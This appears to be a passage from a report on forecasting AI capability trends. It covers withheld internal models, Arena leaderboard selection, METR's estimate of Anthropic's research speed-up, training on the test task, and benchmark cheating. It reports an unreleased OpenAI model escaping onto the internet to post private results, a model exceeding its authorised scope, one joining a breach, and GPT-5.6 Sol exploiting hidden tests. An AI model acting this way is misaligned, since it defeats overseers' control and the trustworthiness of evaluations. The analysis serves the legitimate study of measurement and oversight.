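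In August, OpenAI was also delaying GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of 2026, because it could not rule out that the model was too capable in cybersecurity, according to Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos*. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, but Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

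Xataka describes an Anthropic model, "Model 2", that the company considered appreciably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Anthropic's staff were already using it heavily for programming and for generating data. Because Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, it did not run its full set of tests on it. The formula for release lag assumes that a withheld model is released later with the usual scores, but some withheld models may never get those scores.

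According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training its unreleased Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. All three were still internal in early November. Including such models changes the trend. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model estimated the company's recent speed-up at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR later estimated 1.9 times, using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and attributed the higher figure to including new models that Anthropic had not released.

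On 24 November 2026 Axios published an article based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Business Today's summary, the unreleased models at both companies were far more capable than the public ones, and the companies were considering whether to offer them only for particular uses, such as business, science and mathematics. Some staff wanted to stop training new models. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that neither company had formally decided to stop developing or releasing models.

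If the companies do withhold their best models, public scores could level off while progress continues. Scores would also level off if the companies trained less, as OpenAI did when it paused work on its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The two cases call for opposite forecasts, but forecasters can't use public scores to tell which one is happening.

Outsiders still learn something about models that developers keep internal. An unreleased version of Claude reportedly helped a mathematician produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Such a result shows that the model is strong at something, but it can't be plotted on a trend because nobody has given earlier public models the same problem with the same expert help. Benchmark scores have also leaked. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show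 why* reports that OpenAI had told an unreleased model to keep its benchmark results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks later.

Holding back closed models would also distort comparisons between developers. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If the leading companies stopped releasing their best models, the measured gap would shrink even if open developers were no closer to catching up.

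### One model, several versions

Developers increasingly offer the same underlying model with different safeguards. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, but selected testers get a version that accepts them. Companies also keep versions without safeguards for internal research. One such version of GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI cyber test in July 2026.

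A benchmark usually counts a refusal as a failure. Suppose last year's model solved 60% of a set of cyber tasks and refused none. This year's model could solve 80%, but its safeguards block 40% of the tasks, regardless of difficulty. Its public score is 0.6 × 80%, or 48%, which is 12 points lower than last year's even though the model's ability rose by 20 points.

Forecasting what ordinary customers could do with a model requires scores measured with safeguards, while forecasting what a thief or rogue employee could do requires scores measured without them. A series that switches from one to the other partway through is not suitable for either forecast. Testers can avoid this by reporting refusals separately from failures and stating which version of the model they tested.

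Versions of a model can differ in quality as well as safeguards. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking. Meta released a different version for download, and users who tried it wondered why Maverick had ranked so high.

### Choosing which scores to publish

Visitors to Chatbot Arena enter a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their games. On the usual Elo scale it can be written as

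P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_j − s_i)/400))

where s is a model's score. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes.

Developers may test unreleased models there under made-up names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from two million of these contests and found that a few companies were testing many variants at once. Meta had 27 on the main site shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 if one counts the separate ranking for vision. Google had ten. Only the score of the released model became public. (Several members of the team work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the Arena, as they point out themselves.)

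The highest of several scores tends to belong to a model that was lucky with its voters. If all the variants are equally good, the highest measured score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high with ten variants and about 2.0 with 27.

The size of this gain is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the process, but their paper reports the result inconsistently, as roughly 100 points for ten variants in one place and roughly 50 points for twenty in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve and that the researchers' choice of its width determined the result. LMArena estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

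LMArena's number is plausible. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. But *Feedback on Figure 7*, the technical note defending the Arena, describes a simulation of identical submissions. Real variants differ in quality, so when a company picks the one with the highest score, part of its advantage is real and part is luck.

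Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the Arena itself. They submitted the same model twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between the two entries. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so LMArena is right that chance easily explains the difference. They then submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Those margins overlap too, but the difference between the scores is about twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real.

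LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is a fair defence of a ranking, but it is less reassuring for a trend. A company that chooses among 27 variants by the votes of Arena visitors will get the one that suits those visitors best, and the gain may not carry over to other work. The slope would be unaffected if every company had always done this, but a company that goes from testing one variant to testing 27 adds a one-time gain that looks like ordinary progress.

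LMArena also denies that its policy was secret or unfair, saying that it has published rules for testing unreleased models since March 2024 and lets any developer submit as many variants as capacity allows. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought LMArena's first reply skipped the most interesting point, that companies have an incentive to game the ranking if they can test dozens of models and publish only the best score. He added that hiding the other scores makes it harder for the public to judge how well those companies are doing. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive, which removes most of the luck from the score. LMArena still gives the scores of unreleased variants only to their developers.

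Companies also choose which benchmarks to report. R&D World's table of Mythos Preview results has 19 rows, but GPT-5.4 has a score in only nine of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only eight. The ECI can handle missing scores if they are unrelated to how well a model did. But if a company leaves out tests where its model did worse than expected, the estimated capability is too high. Outsiders can run the missing tests on a model they can use, but for a withheld model they have to rely on the scores the company published.

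### Trends without training compute

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it published the number of parameters and training tokens, so anyone could calculate the training compute. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted these figures, and leading companies now rarely disclose them. Epoch AI's tables of ECI scores leave the training compute column blank for OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-5.2 Pro and for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In *Data on AI Models*, Epoch explains that its charts show only models for which it has estimates, and that what companies publish limits how many estimates it can make.

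A capability trend needs only scores and dates, so forecasters can continue it without compute figures, but they lose the ability to explain it. The table divides the yearly gain of 0.55 units that Ho and colleagues estimated, using their average k and three assumptions about how fast training compute grew.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Gain from compute | Gain from better recipes |
|---|---|---|
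| 3-fold | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 4.4-fold | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 10-fold | 0.39 | 0.16 |

If compute stopped growing, progress would continue at about two-thirds of its previous pace in the first row but at less than a third in the last. A forecaster who can't observe compute can't tell which row is closer to the truth, even if the trend line fits well.

Withholding the strongest models also makes the remaining sample less representative. Fits of ability against compute now rely on older models and on open-weight ones, whose developers tend to publish more. If the leading companies have better training recipes, a curve fitted to open-weight models will underestimate the ability those companies can reach with a given amount of compute. Zhang and colleagues' estimates of attainable scores have this weakness because most of their data came from open-weight models.

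OpenAI published its pretraining losses in November 2026, as Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) mentions. This was a step towards openness, but a loss doesn't show how much compute was used to reach it. If outsiders had both figures for a few models, they could check a scaling law at the scale where it matters most for the first time in years.

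### What would help, and what it would cost developers

The simplest fix is to date models by when their training ended. This removes the effect of release lag for every model that someone eventually tests, and developers only have to publish the month. But rivals would learn from it how fast the company is working and how long it has held back a finished model. The end date can also be ambiguous, because a company may continue post-training for months after pretraining ends.

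A chart dated this way is always incomplete for the most recent months. With a nine-month lag, a chart drawn in December 2026 would be complete only up to March. Forecasters would have to leave out the later months, or they would mistake missing models for a slowdown.

Giving evaluators access before release adds the strongest models to the trend. METR tested DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement, according to the list of evaluations in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It could do this because anyone can download them, but it needs the developer's permission to test a withheld model.

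METR's 2026 review of Anthropic gives an idea of how much time and access an outside review takes. It lasted from 12 August to 29 October. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the report, METR received internal scores and compute figures and held about 15 interviews with key staff, and two of Anthropic's specialists spent a great deal of time helping. The compute figures let METR rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up, which nobody could have done from public data.

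In return, Anthropic could remove anything from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check. The public therefore has an independent conclusion but must trust much of the reasoning behind it.

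A developer that opens its records to outside reviewers also risks an unfavorable review. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR reviewed that part of the report with access to non-public material and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim.

A company can also publish its own series. Anthropic has done this since Mythos Preview with the AECI, which combines the ECI's method with internal benchmarks. Outsiders can't examine those benchmarks, and Anthropic has shared the scores only as a chart, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant, had to read the numbers off the image. Publishing them as a table would take almost no effort. Running every test on a model the company doesn't intend to sell would take more, and the results would show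 competitors how far ahead it is.

Outsiders can partly check such a series by comparing it with the ECI for models that have both scores. If the two agree closely for released models, the company's score for an unreleased model is more believable, provided the company hasn't changed its set of benchmarks in between.

The law currently adds little information about unreleased models. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of their internal models, but they file these reports privately with a state office. Transformer notes that the law sets no minimum for what the reports must contain. Companies lobbied against an earlier version that would have made the reports public.

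Developers might find it easier to publish an unreleased model's scores after a delay. METR's report on Anthropic includes a model from 2022 that the company never released. A score that old is of little use to rivals, but it lets researchers correct the historical trend and see how far the public record lagged behind unreleased models at the time.

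## Has progress sped up again since late 2025, and what caused it?

Anthropic has probably improved its models about twice as fast since late 2025 as it did in the year and a half before, at least on tasks with clear specifications. The best evidence comes from METR's review of the company, which covered unreleased models. The public record for the whole industry shows no comparable change. Researchers disagree about how much of Anthropic's speed-up comes from using AI to do AI research and how much comes from ordinary causes such as hiring and bigger budgets.

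### METR's estimate

The main source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR wrote after 11 weeks of access to the company's data and staff. METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By this measure, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

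In a vaguer overall judgement, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the project staff hold this view, though some disagree. The staff had reasons to expect a smaller speed-up. According to METR's summary of the report, research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so a large speed-up would probably need some other input to grow remarkably fast.

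METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free access to their models. Its estimate is therefore more independent than anything Anthropic publishes about itself, but it still uses Anthropic's data and index.

### How the AECI differs from the ECI

The AECI uses the ECI's statistical method but adds internal benchmarks and unreleased models. Problems in internal benchmarks are less likely to have leaked into training data. But Anthropic's researchers know which tests the company watches, and may improve its models on those tests more than on other work.

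METR's estimate also follows a single company, while the ECI record follows the best public model from any developer. A company that starts behind its rivals can improve faster than the record for a while, even if the record does not speed up.

Progress would appear to accelerate if the newest benchmarks spread strong models further apart than older benchmarks did. Stretching the whole scale evenly would not have this effect, because it wouldn't change METR's ratio of slopes.

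### Which models and which curve

Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower than METR's. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Opus 5.5's system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The Haiku 5.5 card put it at 1.7 times, before METR added the newer, unreleased models.

Anthropic had earlier fitted a straight line to eight of its leading models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic released later, scored only one point above the line. From these models alone, one could reasonably conclude that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the old pace had continued. Mowshowitz accepts this as a valid reading of the public models but says the unreleased ones rule it out.

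A jump could still account for part of the rise. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart with other trend lines. The figures are approximate because dprkay relied on an AI model and a published image to redraw it.

| Estimate | Curve | New slope divided by old slope |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | Change of slope | 1.7 |
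| METR, with newer unreleased models | Change of slope from October 2025 | 1.9 |
| dprkay, without the mid-sized Sonnet models | Jump at Mythos, then a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, allowing for a delay | Jump at Mythos, then a new slope ten weeks later | 1.69 |

The lower ratios seem to come mostly from a different baseline. dprkay puts the recent slope for Mythos-class models at 27 to 29 points a year, and METR's trend line also rises by about 29 points a year. But METR's baseline ends in October 2025, while dprkay's runs until Mythos, so it includes some strong models from the months in between.

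Leaving out Mythos-class models makes the recent trend look even steeper, at 34.8 points a year. dprkay points out that this pace can't last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. The smaller models probably improved so fast because Anthropic could train them on the outputs of Mythos, a technique called distillation, which lets them catch up quickly but not pull ahead.

dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is wide enough to include both figures. With so few models, the data can't settle whether the company changed pace once, jumped and then changed pace, or has been speeding up gradually.

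### Why the public record looks different

Epoch AI's line for the best public reasoning models was still rising by about 14 points a year in September 2026, the same rate as since late 2024. Release lag explains some, but probably not most, of the contrast with METR's finding. Anthropic's newest models don't appear in the public record, but on METR's chart, two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. That gap is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace, by dprkay's calculation.

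Another possibility is that Anthropic was simply catching up. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026) that the company had been behind on the ECI before Mythos. He also suggested that Mythos could be a fluke, because a single model should hardly change the best estimate of a trend.

Catching up can't easily explain the whole difference, though. If AECI and ECI points are about the same size, and Anthropic gained 29 points in a year while the public record gained 14, Anthropic would have had to start 15 points behind to end the year level with the record. That is about a year of progress at the public rate. Yet on METR's software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, compared with 5.9 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a month later. This suggests Anthropic was less than a year behind in programming, although it may have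 trailed by more in other subjects that the ECI covers.

So Anthropic may now be ahead of the public record, its internal benchmarks may favour its own models, or the public record may show an acceleration when it includes more of the recent models. METR had the scores needed to examine whether the benchmarks favour Anthropic's models, but outsiders don't.

### How much faster research must have become

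METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Compute was responsible for much of the earlier progress and its contribution presumably stayed the same, so other factors would have had to improve much faster to speed up progress overall.

Ho and colleagues estimate a yearly gain of 0.55 units, with compute contributing about 0.25 and recipes about 0.30. If the total gain rises to 1.9 times 0.55, or 1.045, and compute still contributes 0.25, recipes must contribute 0.795, which means improving about 2.7 times as fast as before. That figure would be 2.3 if compute had contributed only 0.18 units of the original gain, and 4.1 if it had contributed 0.39.

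These numbers describe the whole industry rather than Anthropic, so they are only a rough guide. But they show that doubling the pace of capability growth takes more than doubling the pace of research. "Recipes" here broadly includes better algorithms, better data, more RL tasks and more experiments, whether AI or a larger staff produced them.

### The evidence that AI assistance is responsible

METR attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Infobae reports that METR's estimate is about 80% and very uncertain. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and rarely makes important contributions entirely on its own.

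The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's strongest internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that with Claude Mythos 5. METR gives these answers very little weight. Employees gave them with little thought in informal Slack polls, and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company.

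A simple formula shows why. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes faster by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI makes half the work 12 times as fast, the project speeds up by only 1.85 times, because the other half still takes as long as before. Faster programming doesn't shorten the wait for a training run to finish, for example.

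METR had objected to Anthropic's surveys before, when Anthropic used one to argue that the risk was low. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It also cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. The same doubts apply now that the surveys suggest a large effect.

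Records of staff output are harder to exaggerate. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who was first author on METR's original time-horizon study, argues that this implies coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. In one standard economic formula, research output is proportional to code^s × (other work)^(1−s). If coding has a weight s of one third and other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles research output.

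Kwa's argument assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025, and that new code is no wordier. AI makes code easier to write, so staff may now merge a lot of code that nobody would previously have thought worth writing. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His baseline also ends in 2024, before the period in which METR looked for a speed-up. AI tools had already begun to help during 2025, so part of the eightfold increase happened during METR's slower period.

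An outside estimate made just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview is lower. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic by the spring. Engineering is only part of research, so the effect on research as a whole was presumably smaller.

That is hard to reconcile with AI assistance being the main cause from the beginning. Engineers working 1.4 times as fast can't by themselves make recipes improve 2.7 times as fast. A new model can also help only with later models, which take months to train, so Mythos Preview can't explain anything that happened in late 2025. This is consistent with METR's view that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. According to the TasteVal benchmark, AI models' research skill also began to improve faster around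 December 2025, which fits with their help becoming more important during 2026.

METR's tests of individual models can show whether a model is able to help with research, but not how much faster its developer is making progress as a result. In September, METR (2026) had ten working days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. It used five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

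If AI assistance is now the main cause, progress could speed up further, because each better model would help build the next. METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident about this, because its view of those limits changed several times as it received more information.

### Other possible causes

Todd also suggested in the spring that Anthropic might have trained Mythos with an unusually large amount of compute. Mythos cost users about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, five times the compute adds about 0.27 units of ability, or half a year of progress at the old rate. That nearly matches Mythos Preview's five-month lead over Anthropic's earlier trend.

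Compute may therefore explain the jump even though METR rules it out as the cause of the speed-up. dprkay suggests that Mythos may have used as much compute as Anthropic's long-run trend would predict, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used less, which could reconcile the two claims. Todd pointed out that a company that increases compute unusually quickly brings future progress forward and can't keep doing so. A larger training run doesn't explain why Anthropic's models kept improving quickly after Mythos.

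The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano reportedly find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up. This needn't contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute as a cause. Besides training compute, Anthropic spends money on experiments, data, RL tasks and staff. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring. One called it the most important cause, and the other called it one of the two most important. In another quotation, the researcher's preferred explanation is redacted to "non-AI factor".

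However, an input that has always grown quickly can't explain a change of pace. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. If it grew just as fast in 2024, it was already contributing to the old trend. Crediting hiring or spending therefore requires evidence that its growth accelerated around late 2025. METR received headcount data, but the public can't use them to check this.

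OpenAI's Pachocki credits the fall in his company's pretraining loss during 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute. His explanation concerns a different company and a different measure, so we can't infer from it what happened at Anthropic. But it does show that a developer can have an unusually good year because of investments that began long before AI models became useful researchers.

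The causes are hard to separate, even with full access, because a company that hires more people also buys them more AI assistance, and better assistance makes each new experiment more worthwhile. A cleaner test would randomly assign comparable projects to teams using either the newest internal model or one from a year earlier. That would measure the effect of AI assistance on individual projects, but not on the whole company.

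### Why the estimate could be too high or too low

The AECI mostly covers tasks that software or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR acknowledges the speed-up might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. AI assistance may favour progress on gradable tasks, because an agent can try many ideas overnight if a program can check which ones worked. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that success on real research tasks inside OpenAI has grown far more slowly than benchmark trends would suggest.

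Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would raise METR's ratio even if the estimate of the current pace is correct. A recent slope of 29 points a year and a ratio of 1.9 imply an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. If the company's normal rate were 18, the speed-up would be only 1.6 times. But the public ECI record has also risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, so the baseline doesn't look especially low for the industry.

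The estimate may also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and a single slope since October 2025 would average out that rise. It also found that gains on the AECI had sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. dprkay suggests that indices like the AECI may tend to produce straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models. If so, the AECI could hide a gradual acceleration.

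Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to weigh these points. The published case relies more heavily on the AECI than METR's reasoning did in its full report of about 100 pages. METR also says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it might not settle the question.

### Anthropic's own account

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR used one of the indicators in the private version to calculate that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly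 two" would have been more informative.

METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for the acceleration of research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

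Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to quantify. In the statement ETV Bharat printed on 6 November, he promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood relative to its safety policy.

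## Do benchmark scores mean the same after training targets change?

A benchmark contains a small sample of tasks, and forecasters treat the score as a guide to a much wider range of work. The score becomes a worse guide when developers start training models on tasks that resemble the test. Scores can then rise faster than ability across that wider range, even if no test question appears in the training data.

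A change in training targets may alter what a benchmark gain means without altering the benchmark's trend. Suppose that models' performance on test-like tasks and on other work both improve by 10 points a year, until developers shift their effort towards the test-like tasks. After that, performance on test-like tasks still improves by 10 points a year, but performance on other work improves by only 5. A statistical test would find no break in the benchmark's trend, even though a 10-point gain now comes with half as much progress on other work.

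### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) named this practice "training on the test task" and measured its effect. They distinguish it from contamination, in which test questions leak into the training data. Researchers agree that contamination is a fault, but the paper treats training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Some developers had begun to mix examples of instructions and answers into their pretraining text. Stability AI rewrote some of its text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta trained on the test task less directly, by choosing the data mixes for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by how well trial models did on benchmarks.

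The team tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It divided them at November 2023, around the time when developers' technical reports began to mention these practices, and fitted

score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × I

Here r is the score from random guessing, C is pretraining compute, and c is the value of log compute at which scores begin to rise above chance. I is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. This advantage was more than 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. A forecaster who compared scores with compute would attribute those points to better training recipes.

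Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same material before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. This took very little compute compared with pretraining. The older models, some of which had scored no better than random guessing, improved far more than the newer ones, and the newer models' advantage became small and statistically insignificant.

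The team also reproduced the advantage by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the same material. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. When the team fine-tuned both groups further, the gap disappeared again.

The newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions, but there was little sign that they knew more. Their advantage depended on the question format, so memorised test answers probably don't explain the results. On ARC and HellaSwag, testers normally check which answer the model finds most probable as a continuation of the question, without listing the options, and newer models had no clear advantage in this format. A large advantage appeared when the team listed the options and asked the model to choose, as MMLU does, and the advantage on MMLU disappeared when the team tested it without listing the options.

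The team measured overall progress by comparing the best scores at each level of compute before and after November 2023. Giving the models equal preparation reduced the apparent improvement to about a sixth of its original size. It also moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one model by 21 places.

The MMLU result is easier to interpret than the mathematics result. Few users need a model that is good at choosing between options, but a model that has practised on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems may well be better at mathematics. The GSM8K experiment shows that older models could have caught up with the same practice, but this doesn't mean the newer models lack real skill. Heavy fine-tuning could also hide some real differences between models, though it didn't hide all of them, because models with more pretraining compute still scored higher afterwards.

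Equal preparation also made scores easier to predict. Without it, the older models scored near chance on MMLU until pretraining compute reached about 10^22 operations. After training on 64,000 examples, they began to improve at about 6 × 10^20 operations, and log compute explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. Some of the irregular task curves that Lourie and colleagues found may therefore reflect uneven preparation.

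The study found a similar pattern in chat models, but none of its models had been through the large-scale RL used to train reasoning models. The method is also hard to apply to today's leading models. Evaluators would need enough suitable training tasks, but the leading developers keep their own tasks private. Evaluators would also need permission to fine-tune models that can't be downloaded.

### Agent benchmarks

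Developers now train agents on whole tasks, such as repairing software through a command line, and screen those tasks for overlap with benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meaning. This screening helps to show that a model hasn't memorised the test. But command-line training still resembles a command-line benchmark afterwards, and developers who want a better command-line agent wouldn't remove that resemblance.

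Information about a test can also reach a model even if the training data shares no text with the test. *BaitBench* (2026), a study of agents that take shortcuts, lists repeated scoring on the same held-out problems as one way this happens. Choosing a data mix by its benchmark scores is a mild version of this.

Developers could target METR's time horizons in this way too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR published descriptions of its tasks, and that only 14 samples in the original suite took people between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. Most tasks of that length were hacking contests or machine-learning engineering, so a developer could buy or generate similar ones for training. This doesn't show that any developer has done so to raise a time horizon, and developers have good commercial reasons to train those skills anyway. METR has since enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228.

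Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark with a set-up that recent RL has not focused on. This is the best sign that targeting has affected trends, though it is indirect.

### One model, two harnesses

Most agent tests run a model through a harness, the software that shows it the task, carries out its actions and keeps track of earlier steps. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of interactive puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which doesn't favour any developer. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing context, the text a model can use at one time.

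OpenAI's claim that Astra had saturated the benchmark holds only for its 99.9% score with the harness. The foundation uses the lower score, 62.7%, to compare Astra with other models. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in late July, so comparing that with 99.9% would show a gain of about 70 points in six weeks, just over half of it from the harness.

The 99.9% score is still a useful measure of what Astra and OpenAI's software can do together, but it is hard to use it to extend a trend. Older models might also have scored higher with software their developers had designed for them, which would make the difference between generations smaller.

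### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

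METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or four and a half doublings. At the pace since 2023 of one doubling every 129 days, that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress.

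None of the rules for scoring attempts that involve cheating is obviously right. A model that cheats may have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting these attempts as failures can underestimate its ability. A model that finds the answer in a hidden file hasn't shown that it could have produced the answer itself, so counting such attempts as successes can overestimate its ability. Leaving them out removed all the data from several long tasks that mattered most for the estimate.

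METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. That is a reasonable way to assess risk, but it means Sol's result can't be independent evidence that the trend continued.

Cheating also makes old and new scores harder to compare. RL can reward a model for exploiting an imperfect checker, much as Gao and colleagues' models learned to exploit a reward model. A change in training could therefore change how often models cheat. If they cheat more with each generation, METR's usual rule will make progress look slower than a rule that ignores cheating would. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often models cheat.

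### Why METR distrusts horizons above 16 hours

Ordinary benchmarks have a maximum score. Lee notes that the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model could hardly score much higher without cheating.

Time horizons have no maximum, but the estimates become unstable when the tasks are too easy for the model. METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes to find the point where the model succeeds half the time. The hardest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours. If a model passes most of those, the 50% point lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

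Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people 20 hours, and the slope β of METR's logistic curve is 0.8. Judged on these tasks alone, its 50% horizon would be:

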